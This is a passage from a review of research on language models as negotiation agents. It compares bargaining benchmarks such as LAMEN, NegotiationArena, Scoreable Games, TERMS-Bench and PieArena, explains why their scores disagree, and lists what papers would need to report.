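Only GPT-4.1-mini responded correctly to the buyer's position, and no model responded correctly to the seller's. With o4-mini, the strong seller got $8,700 less than the weak one. The researchers repeated the scenarios without the description of the house, which makes 16 comparisons between a strong and a weak party. The price moved in the expected direction in two of them, moved in the opposite direction in three and did not change in eleven.

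The description made more difference than bargaining power. Without the description, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. Since the nearby sales support a price of about $230,000, a higher price with the description is reasonable. The model may have used evidence about the house's value while mostly ignoring which side had the stronger position.

The prompts may explain part of the clustering at the extremes. Shah and colleagues print two buyer prompts, one for a strong buyer and one for a weak buyer. Both give a target price of $225,000, and a buyer who follows that instruction will hold out for the lowest price in the range. The target price can't explain why GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in five of the six scenarios.

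These results are good evidence that four small models adapted poorly to bargaining power. They do not support the paper's further claim that better models are no better at negotiating, because the researchers did not test any large models.

### Different profiles among larger models

Ríos and colleagues tested six models, including large ones. Each model played NegotiationArena's price game 120 times as the seller and 120 times as the buyer, with 20 games in each role against every model, including itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest profit as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both. In the ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83.35 out of $100 when it made the first offer to GPT-4.1 mini.

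Ríos and colleagues call these patterns "strategic signatures" and contrast them with the expectation that better reasoning would lead all models to one rational strategy. Profits differ widely between models, but profit measures strategy only indirectly, because two models could follow the same plan with different skill. Differences between models also don't prove that any of them is irrational, because bargaining theory often allows many reasonable ways to play when limits are private.

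Bergemann and colleagues measured strategy more directly by recording every offer in their tournament. Their concession rate is the share of its remaining room that a negotiator gives up per round. For example, a seller with a cost of $40 that lowers its price from $80 to $58 gives up $22 of the $40 between its old price and its cost, a rate of 0.55.

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, at an average rate of 0.55. With a cost of $100, its price would start at $304 and, after one concession at that rate, drop to about $192, close to the other sellers' opening prices.

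This table gives each model's average share of the surplus in its deals, and its deal rate where a worthwhile deal was possible. DeepSeek-V3's deal rates are calculated from its other scores.

| Model | Surplus as seller | Deal rate as seller | Surplus as buyer | Deal rate as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 94.0% |
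| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | about 92% | 35.1% | about 94% |

The model o3 was a demanding negotiator and won the largest share of the surplus in both roles, but it did not lose more deals as a result. Its deal rate as a seller was almost the same as GPT-4.1's. Gemini 2.5 Pro won nearly as large a share with a different approach. As a seller, it opened at about the same multiple of its cost as the weaker sellers but conceded more slowly, at a rate of 0.43, and had the lowest deal rate of the five.

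Conceding quickly does not guarantee a deal. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest of the five models, at a rate of 0.67, and had the shortest talks, at 5.72 rounds on average, but it had the lowest deal rate and the smallest share of the surplus. As a seller, it did about as well as GPT-4.1, so its weakness depended on its role.

All five models received the same bargaining advice, including to open aggressively and to make smaller concessions over time, so different instructions don't explain their different strategies. The models may, however, have followed the advice to different degrees. The link between strategy and success is only a correlation across five models. To show that o3's high opening caused its success, the researchers would have to change only its opening and keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

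Bergemann and colleagues argue that o3's approach lets a seller charge each buyer a different price. As a seller, o3 won 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% from a copy of itself. o3 could produce this difference without adapting to the buyer, because a seller that lowers its price in the same way every time still gets more from a buyer who accepts early than from one who waits.

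### How much the studies disagree

The disagreement over whether different models bargain alike is mostly about how researchers describe their results. Shah and colleagues emphasise limited diversity, but in most of their scenarios GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano settled at opposite ends of the range. That fits Ríos and colleagues' finding that each model has its own habits. The models all tend to settle close to the opening offers, but they open at different prices and concede at different speeds. Bergemann and colleagues repeat the claim of limited diversity when discussing earlier work, yet their tournament provides some of the best evidence against it.

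The evidence on adaptation is less consistent. Bergemann and colleagues grouped the products into five price brackets. As a buyer, o3 won 44% to 50% of the surplus in every bracket, so it adjusted its offers well to the product's value. Gemini 2.5 Flash won only 17% in the lowest bracket and 30% in the highest. But Shah and colleagues tested a different skill, the ability to use a stronger bargaining position.

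In two studies described earlier, models responded somewhat to bargaining power. Agents in a hurry got worse prices in the 2024 experiments by Deng and colleagues, and patient buyers got a larger share in Liang and Xu's game, though not as large as theory predicts. The failure that Shah and colleagues found therefore holds for their models and prompts but not for language models in general.

### Similar totals from different trades

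Two groups with the same average result may have bargained differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and programs they call Bayesian agents. Three players trade coloured chips, and each starts with ten of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each player proposes three trades, without any conversation. If both of the others accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade.

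A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every combination of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, then rules out any values that don't fit the others' responses.

In the version with three colours, GPT-4o's groups achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and the human groups 59%. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's groups achieved 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents' groups 74% to 80%.

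People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

Such different trades can produce the same total. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another values them at $0.90. The first gives the second five blue chips in return for green ones.

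| Green chips received | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 1 | −$0.50 | $4.00 | $3.50 |

A green chip is worth the same to both players, so the total depends only on how many blue chips move. In a group of identical models, whatever one copy gives away in a generous offer goes to another copy, so the loss doesn't show in the total. An opponent that accepted generous offers and made none would keep the gain. Qian and colleagues did not test this, because they never mixed people, models and Bayesian agents in one group.

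The models were also too generous within their own groups, often giving away chips early that they could have used in a better trade later.

These results show that two models from different companies can share a generous style but achieve different totals. Both date from 2024. Qian and colleagues tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

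People who use such agents may add variety. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly with one another.

### Varied moves with the same ending

Models can bargain in varied ways without bargaining realistically. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) studied models as stand-ins for human negotiators, for example in policy exercises. A good stand-in should produce the range of outcomes that people would, including late concessions, imperfect deals and some failures. Five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided anything they left unresolved. On each turn, an agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and added a short explanation.

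Andric ran each combination of model, scenario and settings 15 times. Agents that didn't keep structured notes almost never agreed, whether or not the models used step-by-step reasoning, and the authority had to decide in 314 of their 315 runs.

Two models with reasoning failed in opposite ways. In a scenario about rationing electricity, DeepSeek V3.2 followed a different sequence of moves in each of 15 runs, and agents softened their positions in 93% of them, but no run ended in agreement. GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on all 225 turns in each scenario. Counting distinct sequences of moves would make DeepSeek V3.2 look highly diverse and GPT-5.2 completely repetitive, although the outcome was the same every time.

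Andric raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.3 to 1.0, which did not affect the outcomes. Ríos and colleagues found that a higher temperature did not weaken the link between opening and final prices. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the correlation between the two prices rose from 0.71 at a temperature of 0 to 0.90 at 1.0.

Agreement became common when the agents wrote short notes on each side's concessions and the open issues, with 141 of 180 runs ending in agreement. When the program gave the agents a summary of the concessions instead, none of the 15 runs ended in agreement. The outcomes with notes were still unrealistic, because some models compromised almost every time.

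Refusing to agree might be sensible when an authority will settle the matter anyway. To address this objection, Andric ran simple programs that followed fixed strategies under the same rules. Programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, while those that waited for someone else to concede first never reached agreement. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was in the agents' interest, because the game assigns no payoffs. No people played the game, so Andric judges realism against other settings, such as negotiations over US government rules, about a third of which reach full consensus.

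## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly

In February 2024, Bianchi and colleagues judged GPT-4 the best negotiator overall in NegotiationArena. A month earlier, Davidson and colleagues had reported that GPT-3.5 led most categories of LAMEN and that GPT-4 ranked near the bottom in many. Results by role also differed between the early benchmarks, with buyers doing better than sellers in NegotiationArena but worse in AmazonHistoryPrice. All these results can be correct, because a score depends on the game's rules, the opponents and the scoring method as well as the model.

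### GPT-4 at the top and near the bottom

"Best overall" in NegotiationArena is a judgment across three games, with no combined score behind it. GPT-4's clearest lead was as a buyer, where it paid 41 on average for an object that cost the seller 40 and so won 19 of the 20 units of surplus. In the ultimatum game, Claude 2.1 did best as the first player, averaging more than $60 out of $100 against every opponent.

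GPT-4's rank in LAMEN depends on how one counts failed talks. The table gives the average payoffs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against other models, and their ranks among the five models tested.

| Type of game | GPT-4, failures count as zero | GPT-3.5, failures count as zero | GPT-4, deals only | GPT-3.5, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issue, opposed interests | 0.27 (3rd) | 0.34 (1st) | 0.46 (3rd) | 0.61 (1st) |
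| One issue, shared interests | 0.43 (5th) | 0.52 (1st) | 0.87 (1st) | 0.80 (joint 3rd) |
| Two issues, no joint gains | 0.22 (2nd) | 0.19 (4th) | 0.49 (joint 3rd) | 0.52 (joint 1st) |
| Two issues, joint gains possible | 0.21 (joint 4th) | 0.26 (1st) | 0.62 (1st) | 0.61 (2nd) |

In the two cooperative rows, GPT-4 is last or joint last when failed talks are counted and first when they are excluded. It found good terms but often failed to settle in time. NegotiationArena's win rate leaves out ties, including games where nothing changed hands, so it would not show this weakness. That probably explains part of the contradiction, but not all of it, because NegotiationArena's average payoffs do include failed talks. Most gaps in the table are also small compared with their standard errors, and the only clear one is between 0.46 and 0.61 in the first row.

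The benchmarks also used different opponents. In LAMEN's competitive games, GPT-3.5 won 68% of the payoff in its deals with Cohere's command model, 57% against GPT-4, and 50% against each of the other two models. NegotiationArena did not include command, so GPT-3.5 had no such easy opponent there. Its lead over GPT-4 in their direct games is only slightly larger than the standard error.

The two groups may not have tested the same version of GPT-4. Bianchi and colleagues used the one that OpenAI released on November 6, 2023. Davidson and colleagues do not say which version they used, but a game log in their paper dates from September 26, so at least some of their tests probably used an older one. Xia and colleagues used a third version, from January 2024, for AmazonHistoryPrice.

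GPT-3.5 may also have done worse in NegotiationArena because of the wording of one line. The seller's goal was to sell "for" an unstated number of units, and the next sentence gave the production cost of 40. GPT-3.5 sometimes used the cost as the missing number, which is the mistaken goal described earlier. LAMEN's payoff tables have no such omission. This is only a plausible cause, because nobody has tested how GPT-3.5 would have ranked in NegotiationArena with clearer wording.

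### Why buyers won in one test and lost in another

Sellers open in NegotiationArena and buyers open in AmazonHistoryPrice, but this difference does not readily explain the results. If naming the first price helps, sellers should have had the advantage in NegotiationArena and buyers in AmazonHistoryPrice, and the reverse happened. The order of speaking could explain this if opening were a disadvantage, but the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues reported in 2026 is evidence against that. Sellers opened there too, and all five models won a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers.

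Making the first offer helps a negotiator only if that offer is ambitious. Most buyers in AmazonHistoryPrice opened close to their budgets, so going first may have hurt them.

The visible list price in AmazonHistoryPrice is a more likely cause. It is always above the buyer's budget, so a price that looks like a discount can still be a losing deal for the buyer. NegotiationArena has no public price that could mislead a buyer this way.

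In the trial described earlier, Mistral-7B went from a loss to a profit when its budget rose to the full list price. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a larger budget also increases the surplus. Neither group hid or revealed a list price while keeping everything else the same.

The fixed opponent probably also affected the buyers' scores. Sellers in AmazonHistoryPrice can reject an offer without naming a new price, and Xia and colleagues observed that the ChatGPT seller tended to do this. A buyer that gets only refusals has to raise its bid or leave. Some buyers also acted as if they were sellers, and the sum of normalized profits exaggerates losses on products with a small surplus. These problems lower the buyers' totals, but they do not explain why sellers did poorly in NegotiationArena.

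The two results show only that each role was harder under particular rules. Xia and colleagues conclude more generally that playing a buyer is harder than playing a seller, and note that Fu and colleagues found the same in their 2023 balloon game. NegotiationArena is a counterexample to this general claim.

### How much a setting can change

GPT-4's agreement rate rose by almost 50% when LAMEN's prompts showed the round number. This is probably a relative increase, since its average rate in self-play was only 28% with the number shown. Without the number, two sides that open at $900 and $1,000 in rent might move through $925 towards $942 without ever settling. Davidson and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for a negotiator who doesn't know when the talks will end. The same model could therefore look more stubborn in a test that hides the deadline than in one that shows it.

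Prompt changes had an even larger effect in Scoreable Games. Abdelnabi and colleagues divided a model's private reasoning into five steps: score earlier deals, infer what others want, list three candidate deals, choose one and plan the next turn. They then removed steps and measured how often GPT-4's games ended in a successful deal.

| Private reasoning | Successful games, GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| No structured steps | 25% |
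| All five steps | 15% |
| No list of candidates | 45% |
| No list of candidates and no plan | 28% |
| No list of candidates and no scoring of earlier deals | 81% |
| Only the choice of a deal and the plan | 60% |

GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20% of its games when the prompt included all five steps and in 0% when it included none. With the five-step prompt, it succeeded slightly more often than GPT-4. The paper's main comparison gives 81% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5, but the two models used different prompts, each the best one tried for that model. Every other model had to use the prompt chosen for GPT-4.

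In their 2026 reproduction, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested two other models with all 16 combinations of four prompt steps. Every prompt also included the step of choosing a deal. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest with none of the four steps. Qwen2.5-72B's rate stayed between 80% and 95%. The researchers warn that a different prompt could reverse the ranking of two models. In their data, Qwen2.5-72B was ahead with every prompt, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 percentage points.

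### Deciding whether two models have agreed

LAMEN counts a deal when both models' private notes list the same acceptable terms, which Davidson and colleagues call a "soft" agreement. A "hard" agreement also requires both models to write "We agree on all issues," which a model may omit even after agreeing.

| Model | Soft, self-play | Hard, self-play | Soft, cross-play | Hard, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
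| Claude 2 | 61% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 40% | 48% | 34% |
| command | 36% | 18% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 19% | 42% | 25% |
| chat-bison | 19% | 10% | 43% | 18% |

In LAMEN, Claude 2 closed the most deals under the soft-agreement rule, but GPT-3.5 closed the most under the hard-agreement rule. In cross-play, GPT-4 moves from last place under the soft rule to second under the hard one. The payoffs discussed above are based on soft agreements, so GPT-4's poor standing depends partly on which rule is used.

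Both rules are reasonable, but they measure different things. The hard rule tests whether a model remembers a set phrase, while the soft rule can record a deal that neither side has announced. The soft rule can also miss a possible deal. If the landlord writes that $900 is acceptable and the tenant writes $1,100, any rent between the two would suit both, but the rule records no deal because their notes don't match.

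The usual remedy is to separate binding offers from conversation, as NegotiationArena and AmazonHistoryPrice do. In PieArena, which business students also played, Zhu and colleagues had people and models confirm a form listing the contract terms. When two models played, each submitted the final terms separately and a program checked that they matched.

When a benchmark requires structured offers, a model that bargains well can still fail on format. As a seller in AmazonHistoryPrice, Yi-6B completed only 64 of 930 sessions in the required format. A score based on those 64 sessions would reflect a small and probably unusual sample, while counting the other 866 as failed talks would mix formatting errors with bargaining failures. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting format failures separately.

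### Repeating Scoreable Games

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues checked three claims about Scoreable Games: that it allows an objective comparison of models, that its games are diverse and easy to adjust, and that models will act greedily or maliciously at the group's expense when told to. They also found several errors in the code.

Two of these, the lowered minimum score for the company and the use of an earlier deal as the final one, could turn failures into successes. The lowered minimum came from a 10-point bonus. The instructions promised it to the company if all six parties agreed, but the scoring program applied it to every deal. The original paper mentions it only in an appendix, for the greedy version of the game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not recalculate GPT-4's original results, so the size of the effect on its 81% is unknown.

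Leaked secrets were another problem. Parties were supposed to keep their scores private, and Abdelnabi and colleagues treated leaks as a sign that a model had a poor understanding of what others know. In the reproduction, most leaks occurred because a model omitted the two tags that were supposed to enclose its public answer. The program then sent the model's entire output, including its private reasoning, to the other parties.

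Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected this by changing the program to accept answers with small formatting errors and to end the game if it could find no public answer. The table compares the original and corrected programs for the six models most prone to leaks.

| Model | Messages with leaks, original | Messages with leaks, corrected | Successful games, original | Successful games, corrected |
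|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.4% | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6% | 0% | 65% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.8% | 0.4% | 10% | 35% |
| Mixtral | 24.8% | 0% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.2% | 0.3% | 30% | 8% |
| Ministral 8B | 7.1% | 0% | 25% | 22% |

The researchers write that success rates fell because the parties could no longer see one another's secrets. That explanation fits four of the six models, but the other two succeeded more often without the leaks. The corrected rates also exclude games that the program had to end, which made up 40% of Llama 2 13B's games. GPT-4 kept to the format and leaked nothing in the original study, so this error did not affect its result. The reproduction did not include GPT-3.5, so the cause of that model's 25% leakage rate in the original study remains uncertain.

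The models' ranking also changed from game to game. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested only GPT-4 on all five games. The table adds the three models from the reproduction, with 20 runs per game.

| Game | GPT-4 (original study) | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 81% | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Base game, new story | 86% | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 80% | 25% | 35% |
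| Game 2 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 80% | 0% | 55% |

On the base game, Mistral-Small looks almost as good as Qwen2.5-72B and much better than GPT-4o mini. Averaged over all five games, it scores 41%, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-72B and 43% for GPT-4o mini. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, but Mistral-Small's fall from 80% to 0% is too large to be chance. Every game has 55 to 57 acceptable deals out of 720, so this number doesn't explain the changes in score.

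The models rank differently again under the stricter success rule, which counts only deals that satisfy all six parties. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reached such a deal in the base game, although it satisfied the required five parties in 85% of games. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, satisfied all six in 25% of games before the leak was fixed and in about 6% afterwards.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also wrote a simple program to play the game. Each party takes the last proposal and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until it meets its own minimum. The program found a successful deal in 63% of base games, more than GPT-4o mini. It satisfied all six parties in 47%, compared with 33% for GPT-4. In game 1, the corresponding figures were 70% and 10%. Each party stops improving a proposal once it meets its minimum, so the success rate evidently depends more on finding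 an acceptable deal than on bargaining for a good one.

The five games are less varied than they appear, since all are about construction projects. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the original prompt to generate ten more, which were also about construction. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got games about other subjects, including a military budget and conference planning.

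Of the three claims, the one about objective comparison did not hold. The games were easy to adjust, since lower minimum scores or fewer parties led to more agreements, but the researchers found little evidence of diversity. They confirm the claim about greedy and hostile behaviour, though the results with adversaries showed that harm to the group was less consistent than they suggest. The base game may also have become too easy, since two open models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 90% and 95% of games.

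### An opponent with known rules

When two language models negotiate, a poor result may be the fault of either one. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in TERMS-Bench by replacing one side with a program. The program has a hidden reservation price, degree of urgency and attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The tested model has to infer these from prices and messages, but the researchers know them exactly.

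The program concedes according to a formula:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price) + a small random change

The fraction λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's urgency. If a seller's last price was $90, its limit is $50 and λ is 0.25, its next price will be about $80. The program never goes beyond its limit or takes back a concession. A language model puts each decision into words but cannot change it.

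Zhang and colleagues ran the same 1,800 negotiations with every model and scored the 600 without a zone of agreement separately. For the rest, they split performance into two parts:

share of all possible surplus = deal rate × average share of the surplus in deals

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Share in deals | Share of all possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
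| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining room | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

Doubao would rank first among these models by deal rate alone. It closed nearly every possible deal but kept much less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. In the 600 negotiations where any deal would be a mistake, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and the other made one about once.

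Because the researchers know how the program decides, they can also calculate an almost ideal strategy and see why a model falls short of it. They repeated negotiations after giving the model the correct probabilities for the hidden traits, then after revealing the traits themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correct probabilities closed 18% of the gap to that strategy, and full knowledge closed another 53%. The remaining 29% came from using that knowledge poorly. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98% of it remained even with full knowledge. Two models with low scores could therefore need different improvements.

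All 13 models won less surplus when messages gave honest clues about the program's attitude than without such clues. The difference was between 1 and 6 percentage points, and for some models it could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

They also tested whether their ranking depends on the prices. They replaced the invented prices with those of 831 AmazonHistoryPrice products and kept the opponent and scoring the same. For the 11 models tested with both sets of prices, the rank correlation was 0.90. The scores changed, with stronger models tending to gain and weaker ones to lose. A ranking can therefore carry over to new products when the other conditions stay the same, but no two of the early benchmarks had all of those conditions in common.

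The main drawback of this design is its limited realism, because the program's formulas respond to prices and the passage of time but not to arguments. TERMS-Bench can therefore show whether a model reads an opponent well, but not whether it can persuade one. The ideal strategy is also ideal only against this program.

### Separating skill from role and order

PieArena keeps language models on both sides and uses statistics to separate their skill from the conditions of the game. Zhu and colleagues estimate one skill number for each model from all its games at once, using this formula:

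expected share for side A = logistic(skill of A − skill of B + advantage of speaking first + advantage of A's role)

The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and 0 gives an even split. Suppose the buyer's role gives an advantage of 0.4 in some scenario and speaking first makes no difference. Two equally skilled models will then split the surplus about 60 to 40 in the buyer's favour. If the seller gets half, its estimated skill is 0.4 higher than the buyer's. In a simple average of results, the two would look equal unless both had played each role equally often.

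Unlike a win rate, the formula also uses the size of each win. The order of the games doesn't affect the result, whereas it can with Elo, the chess rating system. But the formula assumes that speaking first is worth the same in every scenario, which is doubtful if a first offer can help in one game and hurt in another. A single skill number also can't show that a model does badly against one particular opponent and well against the rest.

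For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept only those that reliably walked away when no worthwhile deal existed and could complete a negotiation over several issues. The final group had 13 models, including some newer ones added during the study. The ranking is therefore useful for comparing capable negotiators, but of little use for estimating how often an average model accepts a losing deal.

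Human results provide a fixed baseline. In a job negotiation over several issues, 23 pairs of business students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible joint surplus on average. When two copies of the same model negotiated, GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. With extra software that tracked the talks and planned each round, these figures rose to 97.0%, 90.3% and 86.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students without the software, but its result with the software did not differ significantly from theirs.

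The software also changed the rankings. In negotiations over several issues, ERNIE-4.5 moved from 12th to 7th place and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th. A PieArena rank therefore reflects both the model and its software, much as a success rate in Scoreable Games reflects both the model and its prompt.

### Nearly every deal closed, at a poor price

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) measures how much a language model earns by selling packages of car options to simulated buyers, and reports deal rates and formatting errors separately. The model sees the package, its cost and some facts about the buyer, such as age band and income band, but not how much the buyer would pay or how patient the buyer is. It has five rounds in which to name a price, accept a counteroffer or leave.

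The models followed the required format in all 7,500 negotiations and closed more than 99% of their deals. But the best model's average profit was $6,749, hardly more than the $6,572 earned by a program that acted at random. A simple program that started high and made concessions earned $14,774. Failed talks count as zero profit, but so few talks failed that the models' low profits came from selling too cheaply.

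Lei cautions that this does not show that language models are bad at pricing in general. The simulated buyer's valuation includes a base amount as well as the value of the options, so some buyers may pay more than the options' list price. A seller who doesn't know this might sensibly stop at the list price. The models also received a summary of the talks before each decision instead of the full conversation, and the buyers responded only to prices.

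PrefBench and TERMS-Bench, both from May 2026, produced different results when comparing language models with simple rules. In PrefBench, a concession rule earned more than twice as much as the best language model, while in TERMS-Bench, 12 of 13 models beat every concession rule tested. These results don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks used different rules, buyers and numbers of rounds. But someone who read only one of the papers could get the wrong idea of how language models compare with simple programs.

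### What a result has to report

Some of the missing information costs nothing to publish. For a result to be comparable with others, a paper would need to give at least the following:

- The exact version of each model and the date of the test, the full prompts, and any software that helps the model keep track or plan.
- The rules of the game, including who opens, which prices both sides can see, how many rounds there are and whether the models know it.
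- The rule for deciding that a deal exists, and the number of games lost to formatting errors.
- The deal rate and the average share of the surplus in deals, as two numbers. Anyone can multiply them to count failures as zero, but nobody can recover them from the product.
- Separate results for games with no worthwhile deal, with a count of broken reservation prices instead of a total in which gains and losses cancel out.
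- Results for each role and each opponent, with the number of games and the margin of error.

A score of 60% in one benchmark does not mean the same as 60% in another. A shared reference point would help, such as a program that concedes 30% of its remaining room each turn. It can play any of the price games discussed here and costs almost nothing to run. If every benchmark reported the program's score in each role, readers could at least see whether a model beat the program in every benchmark, and whether buyers scored low because the models were weak or because the role was hard.
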